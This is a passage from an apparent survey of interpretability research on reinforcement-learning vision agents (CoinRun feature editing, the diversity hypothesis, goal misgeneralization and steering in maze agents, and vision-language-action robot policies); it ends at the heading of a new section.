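A feature may not have an accurate short name, either. The positions of Ms. Pac-Man and four ghosts alone take ten numbers, and the encoder has only 16 features to represent those positions, the pellets, the fruit and anything else the policy needs. Many features therefore probably combine several kinds of information. "Responds to ghosts" could then be true of F13 but leave out most of what it does.

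Alternatively, a vision-language model could supply new, named features. The policy would then need retraining on them, and the explanation would apply to the new agent, not the one that uses F13.

### Building an extractor that people can read

In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi (2025) changed the encoder before training instead of explaining it afterwards. In an ordinary convolutional layer, neighbouring windows overlap. If the windows are eight pixels wide and start every four pixels, most pixels fall into four windows, so one object can produce several responses. Enlarging those responses to the size of the screen puts the highlights slightly away from the object.

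The Interpretable Feature Extractor begins with windows that don't overlap, so each response belongs to one patch of the screen. A small network gives each patch i an importance score based on its features zᵢ. A softmax over the patches, like the one in Levine and colleagues' robot encoder, turns the scores into weights αᵢ, which multiply the features to give αᵢ · zᵢ. The weights form a single mask that can be laid over the screen. Ordinary overlapping layers then process the masked features, because using only non-overlapping windows makes learning less efficient. All the layers are trained jointly on the reinforcement-learning loss.

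Pham and Cangelosi built the extractor into a data-efficient version of Rainbow and compared it with an ordinary convolutional encoder and an earlier attention model, S3TA, on 57 Atari games. They also added it to an actor-critic agent with memory. They report that the masks were accurate, consistent and easy to understand in all 57 games, and they have published videos of them.

This mask is part of the calculation that produces the action, unlike a saliency map computed after training. A patch with a low weight can still be important, because the feature that the weight multiplies may be large. For example, a patch with a feature of 5 and a weight of 0.9 passes on 4.5, while one with a feature of 500 and a weight of 0.01 passes on 5.

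The mask also shows more about where the encoder is responding than about what it has detected there. A bright patch over a ghost could mean that the encoder has detected the ghost's colour, its direction or the pellet beneath it. The layers after the mask are unrestricted, and their outputs are as unnamed as F13. If Qian and colleagues fitted a tree to those outputs, its inputs would still be unnamed.

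A surrogate would be much easier to read if its inputs were image points, as in Levine and colleagues' robot, or distances between named objects, as in Delfosse and colleagues' tree. But someone would still have to find out what each point tracks, and the named objects would include only those the designer chose.

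## CoinRun: reading objects out of a convolutional network and editing them away

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the value estimates of an agent that plays a game called CoinRun back to a convolutional layer, where each activation still corresponds to a position on the screen. They found features there that responded to coins, buzzsaws and enemies, whereas nobody could say what F13 responded to in the Ms. Pac-Man agent. They then edited the weights so that the CoinRun agent stopped responding to one kind of hazard, and counted how often that hazard killed it.

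### The game and the network

In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin at the end, avoiding buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava. Only the coin brings a reward. A program generates every level from scratch, so memorizing a few routes doesn't help. This is the original CoinRun, which differs slightly from the Procgen version. The agent receives a single 64 by 64 colour image at each step and has no memory, so the game paints two small squares in the top left corner of the image, with shades that show the agent's horizontal and vertical speed.

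The network has five convolutional layers. The first has 16 channels and 7 by 7 filters, and the other four have 32 channels and 5 by 5 filters. After every convolutional layer except the second, a pooling step merges each 2 by 2 block of positions into one. Two dense layers of 256 and 512 units follow. The final layer outputs one value estimate and nine action logits, so the actor and critic share every layer except the last.

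The network is a simplified version of the one from IMPALA, which has 15 convolutional layers and connections that let information skip some of them. Hilton and colleagues removed those connections and most of the layers to make the network easier to interpret. Using fewer layers helped most, because it concentrated the object-identifying features in the third convolutional layer, called 2b.

The filter sizes help explain why objects appear there. A unit in the first layer receives input from a patch 7 pixels wide, and a unit in 2b from a patch 24 pixels wide, which is probably enough to cover a coin and the wall beside it. By the fifth layer the patch is 78 pixels wide, wider than the screen.

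The researchers trained the network with PPO for about 2 billion time steps, and it then failed roughly one level in 200. Each step of delay multiplies the value of the coin by 0.999, so the value estimate is close to the probability of finishing the level, reduced slightly for the time remaining.

### From the value estimate to a few features

Let A(x) be the activations of layer 2b on image x, and F the rest of the network up to the value output, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). The simple attribution described earlier multiplies each activation by the current slope of the output with respect to that activation. This fails when the output has levelled off. If the value rises by 0.02 as a coin activation goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the slope at an activation of 2 is zero, so the coin gets no credit for the increase.

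Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients, which average the slope over a straight path from zero to the actual activations:

attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(α·A(x)) dα,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In the example, the average slope is 0.01, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives the coin its full 0.02. The attributions over all positions and channels add up to V(x) − F(0), the difference between the value estimate and what the network would output if every activation in the layer were zero.

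With 32 channels at every position, this is still too much to read. The researchers therefore computed attributions for a few thousand frames and arranged them in a matrix R, with one row for each position in each frame and one column per channel. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates R as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

R ≈ W·H

Each row of H defines a feature as a combination of channels, and W gives the amount of each feature at each position. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers first put the positive and negative parts in separate rows.

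Here is an invented example with three channels, in percentage points of value.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | +4 | 0 | +2 |
| Edge of the coin | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Buzzsaw | 0 | −6 | 0 |

Separating the signs and dropping the empty rows leaves (4, 0, 2), (2, 0, 1) and (0, 6, 0). Two features, h₁ = (2, 0, 1) and h₂ = (0, 1, 0), reproduce these rows exactly as 2h₁, h₁ and 6h₂. A person then looks at the image patches where h₁ is most active, sees coins, and labels h₁ a coin feature.

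In the real network, most features were close to a single channel, as expected in a layer with ReLU, which acts on each channel separately. The researchers therefore avoided the kind of mixing that made the paddle game's coordinates unreadable.

### The objects and their effect on the value

One example had four features, labeled "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". Coins usually raised the value estimate, and enemies and buzzsaws usually lowered it. Factoring the activations instead of the attributions gave more features for scenery, such as the ends of platforms and the corners of boxes. Hilton and colleagues preferred attributions because they reflect both what causes a response and whether that response matters to the output.

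The labels are approximate. The coin feature also responded to the speed display when the agent was moving right at full speed, since a channel can detect one thing in the corner of the screen and something unrelated elsewhere. Some attributions had the wrong sign. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature raised the value at one position and lowered it at the next. The researchers' best guess is that the network divides credit between correlated objects in odd ways. If a coin and a long wall always appear together and should raise the value by 2 points, the network can add 1 point for each, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall.

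The method works equally well from any of the nine action logits, but the study concentrates on the value, so its attributions give little information about how a coin or an enemy changes the probability of jumping.

### Failures and false detections

The researchers stepped through a few of the levels that the agent failed. In one, an enemy hid a buzzsaw from view while the agent was in the air. The agent drifted too far right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for it to avoid. In another, the platform the agent was about to land on moved below the edge of the screen. Both failures happened because the agent has no memory. In a third level, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which also made it step off a box and onto an enemy. The researchers chose these cases by hand, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is.

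To find errors in the value estimate, Hilton and colleagues looked for steps with an unusually high or low advantage. They found two cases in which the network responded to an object that wasn't there, which they call hallucinations. In one, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature, and the value rose from 95 to 98 per cent. In the other, the agent itself, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature, and the value fell from 94 to 85 per cent.

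The second error is larger. If finishing the level is certain, a rise from 95 to 98 per cent is equivalent to the coin being about 30 steps closer, whereas a fall from 94 to 85 per cent is equivalent to a one in ten chance of dying. Each error lasted a single time step and did not affect the agent's behaviour, possibly because it was so brief or because the policy head depends less on the feature than the value head does. Keeping the false object on the screen for longer would help distinguish these explanations.

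### Making the agent blind to one hazard

To remove a feature with direction v, the researchers used the projection matrix

P = I − v·vᵀ / ‖v‖²

which subtracts from any set of channel activations the part that lies along v. With v = h₁ = (2, 0, 1), the activations (4, 3, 2) become (0, 3, 0): the coin is gone and the buzzsaw channel is untouched. They built P into the weights of the next convolutional layer, so the edited network runs like the original but ignores that direction everywhere on the screen.

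They made one network blind to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left, and tested each on 10,000 levels. They also tested the original network with the buzzsaws made invisible. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
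| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Deaths by buzzsaw rose about 34-fold after the first edit, and deaths from other causes did not rise. The second edit was slightly less selective, raising deaths from right-moving enemies from 12 levels to 97. That increase is too large to be chance, although Hilton and colleagues report no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. They note that enemies can turn round, so an enemy that was moving left when the agent should have reacted may have been moving right when they collided.

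These results are stronger evidence than the attributions that the policy uses the features. A value attribution explains the critic's output, which doesn't affect play once training is over. The extra deaths can only have come through the logits, so the policy must depend on the feature too. Attributions can also give a buzzsaw a positive score because they divide credit among correlated features, whereas a wrong label would have shown up in the edited network as deaths from some other cause or as generally poor play. The two edits serve as controls for each other, since they show that removing a direction from layer 2b doesn't in itself make the agent hit buzzsaws. Removing a random direction would have been a useful additional control, like the random vectors in the Sokoban study.

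The last row shows that the edit missed much of the agent's buzzsaw detection. Hiding the buzzsaws on the screen removes all visual evidence of them and adds 31.8 points to the failure rate, while the edit adds 12.4, or 39 per cent as much. When the researchers repeated the editing procedure, they could not get above about 50 per cent of the effect of hiding without damaging other abilities. The network evidently also detects buzzsaws in ways the labelled feature doesn't cover. Someone who had seen only the attributions could have assumed that feature accounted for all of the agent's buzzsaw detection.

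### The diversity hypothesis

The readable features were all at the level of objects, whose arrangement CoinRun randomizes. The game's small set of visual patterns and its simple rules stay the same throughout. The earliest layers seemed to consist mostly of memorized colour patterns, and the later ones of mixtures that were hard to decipher. This led Hilton and colleagues to propose the diversity hypothesis, that features people can understand tend to arise at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if the training data is varied enough at that level.

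For the "only if" half, they argue that a network doesn't need to learn general features when it can memorize its training levels, and that people can understand only fairly general features. They don't expect the "if" half to hold strictly, since a feature must also be relevant to the task, but they suspect it usually holds in practice.

To test this, they trained two networks on each size of fixed level set, from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers independently judged whether each of eight features per network consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. For each size, the table shows the two networks' average success rate on new levels and the average of the four sets of judgements.

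| Training levels | Success on new levels (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) | Lowest and highest judgement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20.0 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 12.8 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14.4 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35.0 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68.1 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 84.7 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 83.8 | 70–96 |

All the networks completed more than 99 per cent of their training levels, so training performance would not have revealed any difference between them. Interpretability rises steeply between 1,000 and 30,000 training levels. Below 1,000, its relation with generalization does not hold, because success on new levels improves from 63 to 74 per cent but the share of interpretable features does not increase.

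The judgements are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave 52.5 per cent and the other gave 8.75 per cent. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that the judges could guess how many levels a network was trained on from the smoothness of its value estimates, and that they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

The scoring also marked a feature down if it gave weight to background objects, because the background should not affect the value. But with few levels, the critic can predict the remaining time by recognizing the background, as Raileanu and Fergus found in Ninja. A feature that reliably detects one particular background shape might therefore be easy to understand and still count as uninterpretable, so part of the correlation between interpretability and generalization is built into the measure. Relying on value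 attributions adds to this problem, since the policy of a network trained on 100 levels might use object features that the critic ignores. Repeating the analysis with attributions from the action logits would show whether it does.

The study also found some evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis. The researchers tried to synthesize images that strongly activate a chosen neuron, a technique that works well on classifiers trained on photographs. On CoinRun it produced only clouds of colour, even after they retrained the network with randomly generated artwork. They suspect that the game can be solved by detecting small configurations of pixels, so extra visual variety doesn't force the network to learn richer features.

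### Later evidence

Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, tested the "if" half in a different way. He trained networks to predict CoinRun's reward from pairs of successive frames. The reward is 10 when the agent reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. The data came from nearly 10,000 episodes played by a trained agent. One network's squared error on held-out data was 0.046, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average.

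If varied levels were enough, such a network should have a clear feature for the distance between the agent and the coin. On frames with the coin in view, the best probe for distance had a squared error of 0.86, compared with 1.83 for guessing the average and 1.85 for an untrained network, so the network contained some information about distance, but it was imprecise. Filan also edited 16 successful transitions so that the agent jumped up to a coin above it. The network predicted an average reward of 0.15 for these instead of 10, yet it predicted average rewards between 7 and 10 for images of random pixels.

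This counts against a broad reading of the "if" half, but not decisively. The networks were reward predictors rather than policies, and a network that only has to recognize contact has little need for a general measure of distance. The probes also used each channel's average over the whole image, which discards most information about position. Although the levels varied, the agent probably never met a coin directly overhead, so the training data were not diverse in the respect that Filan tested.

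The summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, raises a different problem. An agent with a five-layer network modelled on the CoinRun one learned the Procgen game Heist from an unlimited supply of levels. In Heist, the agent collects up to three coloured keys to unlock the way to a gem. Some channels in the first layer specialized in individual objects, as the hypothesis might lead us to expect, but the later convolutional layers largely used the same channels for all the keys and the gem, with a different strength of activation for each.

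Superposition could have produced that pattern, so the study also trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries from a larger dictionary. The dictionary entries were shared between objects in the same way. Still, a linear probe on one of these layers identified the current target object with 99.3 per cent accuracy. People could make sense of the features learned from varied levels, but only after they stopped looking for one channel per object.

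A defender of the hypothesis could answer that Heist's layouts vary but the order of the keys is always blue, green, red, so the training data were not diverse in their goals. The same reply works for almost any counterexample, including Filan's, unless someone specifies the level of abstraction and how much variety is required beforehand. Neither study varied the number of training levels, so neither repeats the original test. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandey, 2025) tracked how attention maps shift as CoinRun agents learn, but with only ten levels and a million steps. A broader test would be possible, because Cobbe and colleagues designed all 16 Procgen games to have highly varied levels, and Hilton and colleagues released trained networks for all of them.

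### What the hypothesis implies for training

The table of training levels compares finished networks, but the explanation behind the hypothesis also implies how features should develop during training. With unlimited levels, memorizing never helps, so object features should become clearer as the agent improves on new levels, and then persist. With 100 levels, object features might form early, while the network is still learning what a buzzsaw does, and background features might replace them once the network has played each level often enough to recognize it. Object features might also never form, and a score taken only at the end of training can't distinguish these two possibilities.

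Saved checkpoints could show how the features change during training if an experimenter ran them all on the same frames from new levels and repeated the factorization for each. Removing the feature labelled "buzzsaw" at every checkpoint and counting the additional deaths by buzzsaw would give a less subjective score than human judgement. If removing the feature stops causing additional deaths while the agent still avoids buzzsaws on its training levels, the agent has probably switched to something else, such as a memorized route.

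The experimenter would have to find the buzzsaw direction again for each checkpoint. In the Heist agent, the general pattern of activation persisted between checkpoints, but individual channels changed in detail. A projection that stops the agent from detecting buzzsaws at one checkpoint might remove information about part of a wall at the next.

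## Maze agents: finding and moving the features that mark the goal

Removing a feature from the CoinRun agent made it stop avoiding one kind of hazard. In a maze agent, researchers have also moved a feature by raising its value at a different position on the map, and the agent often walks to that position. They chose this agent because it sometimes goes to where the rewarded object was during training instead of to the object itself.

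### A goal and a place that coincided in training

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a version of the Procgen game Maze, in which a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they later placed it at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. It could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it went to the wrong place, a failure they call goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, agents that had always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level ran to the end and mostly ignored a coin placed elsewhere. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agents ran through it, although the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall.

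If the cheese is always in the corner, a policy that heads for the corner gets full reward without detecting the cheese. Langosco and colleagues therefore widened the region where the cheese could lie during training. Agents trained with wider regions did better when the cheese was placed randomly, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

Features other than location can also stand in for the goal. Another agent learned to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it relied more on colour than on shape.

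### Predicting the route from the maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one of 15 maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its training mazes, the goal was a piece of cheese placed somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. The network has all 15 convolutional layers of the IMPALA design, which Hilton and colleagues cut down for CoinRun.

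Most of the analysis concerns the decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes with a decision square and with the cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so it did not always go to the corner.

They then fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese, using three distances:

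- from the cheese to the top right corner, in a straight line
- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps along the path
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line

All three distances had negative weights, so the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when they were greater. The regression correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4 per cent of held-out mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting "reaches the cheese". Leaving out the distance to the corner lowered accuracy to 75.9 per cent.

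Mini and colleagues also conclude that the agent responds to how close the cheese looks (its straight-line distance) as well as how far it has to walk. The evidence for this is weaker. The two distances, measured from the decision square, have a correlation of 0.886, and dropping either one from the regression lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. When the researchers repeated the regression on 13 of the networks, the weight on the straight-line distance was zero or positive in four, while the other two weights were negative in all 13.

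### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through, after the first residual block of the second IMPALA block, the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 by 16 map of activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these maps for the same maze with the cheese in different places. In 11 channels, a patch of positive activation moved with the cheese. Channel 55 is their main example.

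They tested these channels with a form of activation patching. While the agent was in one maze, they replaced the 11 maps with those from another. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, maps from a maze with the cheese in the same place should have no effect, even if the walls differ. In 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40 per cent when it was somewhere else.

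A second measurement averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. Replacing the 11 channels changed the probabilities by 0.88 per cent when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26 per cent when it was in a random place. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. The cheese's position therefore mattered only for the channels that track it. But 0.88 is well above zero, so they probably also carry information about something else in the maze.

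The 40 per cent figure should be compared with an upper limit, because even moving the real cheese would not change the best action at every decision square. If moving it changed the best action in 45 per cent of cases, for example, the 11 channels would account for nearly all of the cheese's influence.

### Moving the mark

In an invented example, a channel has only four positions. The agent starts at the bottom left, and the cheese is at the bottom right. The channel's activation is 0.6 at the cheese and −0.2 elsewhere. The later layers send the agent to the position with the highest positive activation, or to the top right corner if no activation is positive, so the agent goes to the bottom right. If an experimenter sets the top left activation to 5.5, the agent goes to the top left, even though the cheese and its activation of 0.6 are still at the bottom right.

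Mini and colleagues made this edit in the real network by setting one activation in channel 55 to 5.5 and leaving the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often went towards the corresponding part of the maze instead of the cheese, but the edit sometimes did not attract it, just as real cheese sometimes does not.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and scored how readily the agent would take the shortest path to each target square. For a path of t steps with action probabilities p₁ to p_t, the score is

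P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_t)^(1/t)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.62, but the agent follows the whole path only 24 per cent of the time. The score is therefore not a success rate. For a target 20 steps away, an agent with a score of 0.65 walks directly there in only about one attempt in 5,500.

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score over all target squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the 11 channels to 1.0. This difference compounds over a long path.

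The score fell sharply with distance from the agent's usual route. With seven of the channels edited at once, it was about 0.9 for squares on the path from the start to the top right corner and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off that path. The edits raised the score at every distance, but the agent was unlikely to reach the remote squares before the edits.

Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues show this in heatmaps, without an average score, and conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they did not find. That is plausible, since an edit to 11 channels leaves the other 117 unchanged. But the edits also produce unnatural activations. Channel 55 normally reaches only about 0.6 at the cheese, so 5.5 is roughly nine times its usual value, and the later layers never encountered such a value in training. The edit also replaces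 a whole patch of activation with a single point. Copying the 11 maps from a maze with real cheese at the target, and scoring the result in the same way, would help show whether the edits are weaker because they leave out channels or because their activations are unnatural.

### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues also changed the activations without choosing channels by hand. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, both with the agent at the start. The difference between the two sets of activations, across all 128 channels, is the cheese vector:

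v = A(with cheese) − A(without cheese)

They then multiplied this vector by a number α and added the result to the activations at every step the agent took. Setting α = −1 subtracts the vector. The table continues the invented example, using the same rule for the later layers.

| Case | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cheese | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | bottom right |
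| Without cheese | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | top right corner |
| Cheese vector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | – |
| Cheese vector subtracted | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | top right corner |
| Cheese vector added | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.4 | bottom right |
| Cheese moved to top left, old vector subtracted | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 | top left |

The real network behaved in much the same way. Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03, but adding it had almost no effect. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

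At the starting square, subtracting the vector restores the activations for a maze without cheese by definition, so a change in behaviour there would prove little. The decision square is usually further along, where the agent's new position has changed the image and the activations. Subtraction was not guaranteed to work there, so its success is evidence that the cheese's contribution to the activations stays much the same as the agent moves.

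Subtracting the vector may hide the cheese at one location, as Mini and colleagues suggest. The results fit this explanation better than the idea that the vector encodes a general attraction to cheese, although they introduce it as a way to weaken the agent's pursuit of cheese. If it encoded a general attraction, adding it should strengthen the pursuit, and it should work wherever the cheese lies. With the vector subtracted, the agent behaved as if the cheese were absent in several mazes, although in a few it did not.

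The researchers made a second vector by comparing a maze with an altered version whose open path reached further into the top right corner. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

The policy clearly uses these activations, but that doesn't show that they represent the goal. A policy that avoids cheese could use a channel that marks the cheese's position just as well, if its later layers used the channel with the opposite sign. The cheese was also the only object in the maze apart from the mouse, so the channels might mark any small object that stands out from the walls. The mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) would be suitable for testing this, because some contain a second object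 of a different shape and colour that doesn't affect the reward.

### From a place to a direction

The cheese channels are midway through the network and mark a location. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, examined the last convolutional layer and found channels that correspond to directions. The agent tends to move up when the total activation in channel 121 is high, and right when the total in channel 73 is high.

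The project compared mazes in which the agent stood at the decision square and channel 73 was highly active. The agent went right in 98 per cent of them, whether or not the cheese lay in the training region. Right was the way to the cheese in 98 per cent of the mazes with the cheese inside the region, but in only 33 per cent of those with the cheese outside it. In the rest, it was the way to the corner. (The decision squares inside the region were also closer to the cheese on average, which may account for some of the difference.)

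The later layers therefore respond to the channel in the same way in both kinds of maze. The relation between the channel and the cheese differs between the two kinds, so at least part of the misplaced goal arises before the final layers.

In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, setting channel 121 to zero raised the share in which the agent found the cheese from 40 to 52 per cent. The agent starts at the bottom left, so an upward push is rarely useful in these mazes. The result confirms that the channel pushes the agent up, but removing any upward push might have helped as much, even one unrelated to the corner.

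### An agent with several goals

The Heist agent described in the previous section has four goals (three keys and a gem) and mostly uses the same channels for all of them. The study of that agent, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, found that vectors like the cheese vector were much less effective at steering it towards or away from an object. A cruder method, shifting every activation in a late convolutional layer by the same amount, worked better. In a test maze with no locks and one object in each of four arms, the agent normally went to the blue key first in 93 per cent of trials. Adding 4.8 to the activations sent it to the green key in 94 per cent, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52 per cent.

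The study attributes the first result to how the activations change during an episode. Strongly negative values mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit, and these values rise towards zero as the agent collects each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a constant therefore makes the activations resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. This does not explain why subtracting a constant leads to the red key.

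When the researcher set the activations to zero in three of the arms, the agent entered the fourth in every trial. This is stronger evidence than the results from adding constants, because zero is within the channels' normal range. The agent still avoided the zeroed arms after the researcher shuffled the objects between arms, so the negative values mark places to visit, regardless of which object is there.

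Changing a single sparse autoencoder feature or a single channel could redirect the agent to any of several objects, depending on the value chosen. Most of these edits needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so they are weak evidence of how the agent chooses a target in ordinary play.

The study suggests that agents with one goal may develop dedicated channels, while agents with several goals may use the same channels for more than one. Network size could also explain the difference, because the maze network has three times as many convolutional layers and a smaller network is more likely to reuse channels. Training both designs on both games would separate the two explanations.

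Sparse autoencoders have also helped researchers study maze-solving transformers. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) used them because earlier work had struggled to change behaviour by editing features found with linear probes. The researchers first looked for features that differed between mazes with and without a particular connection between squares, much as the cheese vector compares mazes with and without cheese.

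### Would another network have cheese channels?

Mini and colleagues compared the behaviour of the other maze networks but not their channels. Channel 55 would have no special connection to the cheese in another network, just as F13 had no fixed meaning across Ms. Pac-Man agents. Cheese channels should still be easy to recognise, because each channel is a map and the experimenter can look for a patch that moves with the cheese. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in five networks, so features of this kind can recur across networks.

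The best networks to check are the two that Mini and colleagues left out of their regressions. In training, the cheese was always in the corner square for one network and in the top right 2 by 2 squares for the other. Neither network pursued cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares. Their encoders may never have learned to detect cheese, or they may detect it but the later layers don't use that information. Moving the cheese and checking whether the channels respond would distinguish these cases.

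The same test could show how a different training method changes the goal an agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents trained on randomly generated grid worlds still learned the wrong goals. Agents were more robust when training favoured levels with high regret, where the policy's return is furthest below the best achievable. The more robust agents' encoders may detect the goal better, or their later layers may make better use of a feature that both kinds of agent have.

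One guess in the student project is that the maze agent has two goals because it first learned to go to the corner and later learned to go to the cheese, and training may have ended before the first habit disappeared. An experimenter could test this by saving checkpoints during a new training run, computing the cheese vector at each one, and recording how strongly the channels respond to the cheese and how often the agent goes to it. If the channels already responded to the cheese while the agent still went to the corner, the later change in behaviour would have come mainly from the layers that use those channels.

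## Robot policies built on vision-language models: what action training does to inherited features

The game agents in the previous sections started from random weights, so all their features came from learning to play. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Its features can distinguish a cup from a bottle before robot training begins. Training on robot actions may preserve such a feature, give it a new effect on the arm, or damage it, and the training loss can fall in all three cases.

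### From a vision-language model to a robot policy

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns patches of a picture into vectors called tokens, and a large transformer called the backbone processes those tokens together with the words of an instruction. Developers turn the model into a robot policy in one of two ways.

One way to train a vision-language model to output actions is to divide the range of each motor command into bins, assign each bin to a rarely used token in the model's vocabulary, and train the backbone to predict these tokens. OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter policy built on PrismaticVLM, does this. The method adds few weights, but generating tokens one at a time is slow.

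The other way is to add an action expert, a smaller, randomly initialized network that reads the backbone's features and outputs continuous movements. The policies π0 and π0.5 combine an action expert with PaliGemma, a vision-language model of about 3 billion parameters. The backbone and image encoder then serve as the encoder, and the action expert serves as the policy head.

The action expert in these policies learns by flow matching. Training mixes a demonstrated action a with random noise ω in a proportion τ between 0 and 1, and the network v learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action:

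x_τ = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ω,  L_flow = ‖v(x_τ, τ, o) − (a − ω)‖²

If the demonstrated action is 0.6 and the noise is −1.0, the correct prediction is their difference, 1.6, at every τ. To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in a few steps. Starting from −1.0, four steps of 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4 reach 0.6.

### Blocking the gradient from a new action expert

An action expert that starts with random weights sends arbitrary gradients back into the backbone, which can disrupt features that took an enormous amount of data to learn. Levine and colleagues had the same problem with their PR2 robot, so they first trained the motor layers alone.

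Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, blocked this gradient instead. In π0, the action expert reads the backbone only through attention layers, where it compares its own queries with the backbone's keys and takes a weighted sum of the backbone's values. Driess and colleagues applied a stop-gradient operator, sg, to both. With b for the backbone and a for the action expert, the expert's attention output becomes

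E_a = P_ab · sg(V_b) + P_aa · V_a,

where V holds the values and P the attention weights, which use sg(K_b) in place of the backbone's keys K_b. The operator passes numbers forward unchanged but treats them as constants when computing gradients, so the expert still reads the backbone's features but sends no corrections to them.

Without another training signal, the backbone would never adapt to the robot. Driess and colleagues therefore trained it at the same time to predict action tokens, and mixed in vision-language data such as image captions. The robot takes its actions only from the action expert, so predicting tokens serves only to shape the backbone's features. Freezing the backbone instead gave a reported performance of 0 per cent, because the pretrained features lacked information the robot needed.

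On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the new method to reach similar performance. The stop-gradient probably explains little of this difference, because π0 also lacks the token loss, and a version trained on tokens alone learned about as fast as the new method. On real-robot tasks from DROID, a large and varied collection of demonstrations, the new method scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and the token-only version 0.45, each ±0.09.

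The language-following results better isolate the gradient's effect. A version trained with the same losses but without the stop-gradient had trouble following instructions to put a named item in a drawer. But it followed instructions well on table clearing as long as its training included vision-language data. Blocking the gradient and continuing to train on vision-language data seem to be partly interchangeable ways of protecting the backbone. A design that generated continuous actions with the backbone's own weights, and so added few randomly initialized ones, followed language better than π0, which also fits this explanation.

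All these measurements are of behaviour, so they don't show whether a robot that ignores the word "spoon" has lost its features for spoons or has kept them without using them. Driess and colleagues say that even policies trained with their method sometimes ignore instructions, probably because the scene alone is usually enough to predict the demonstrated action. That would fit the policies that Jiang and colleagues tested, which encoded the newly named object but reached for the old one. *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a study by Grant, Zhao and Wang of three robot policies over more than 25,000 episodes, also found that vision dominates.

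### Visual knowledge before and after action training

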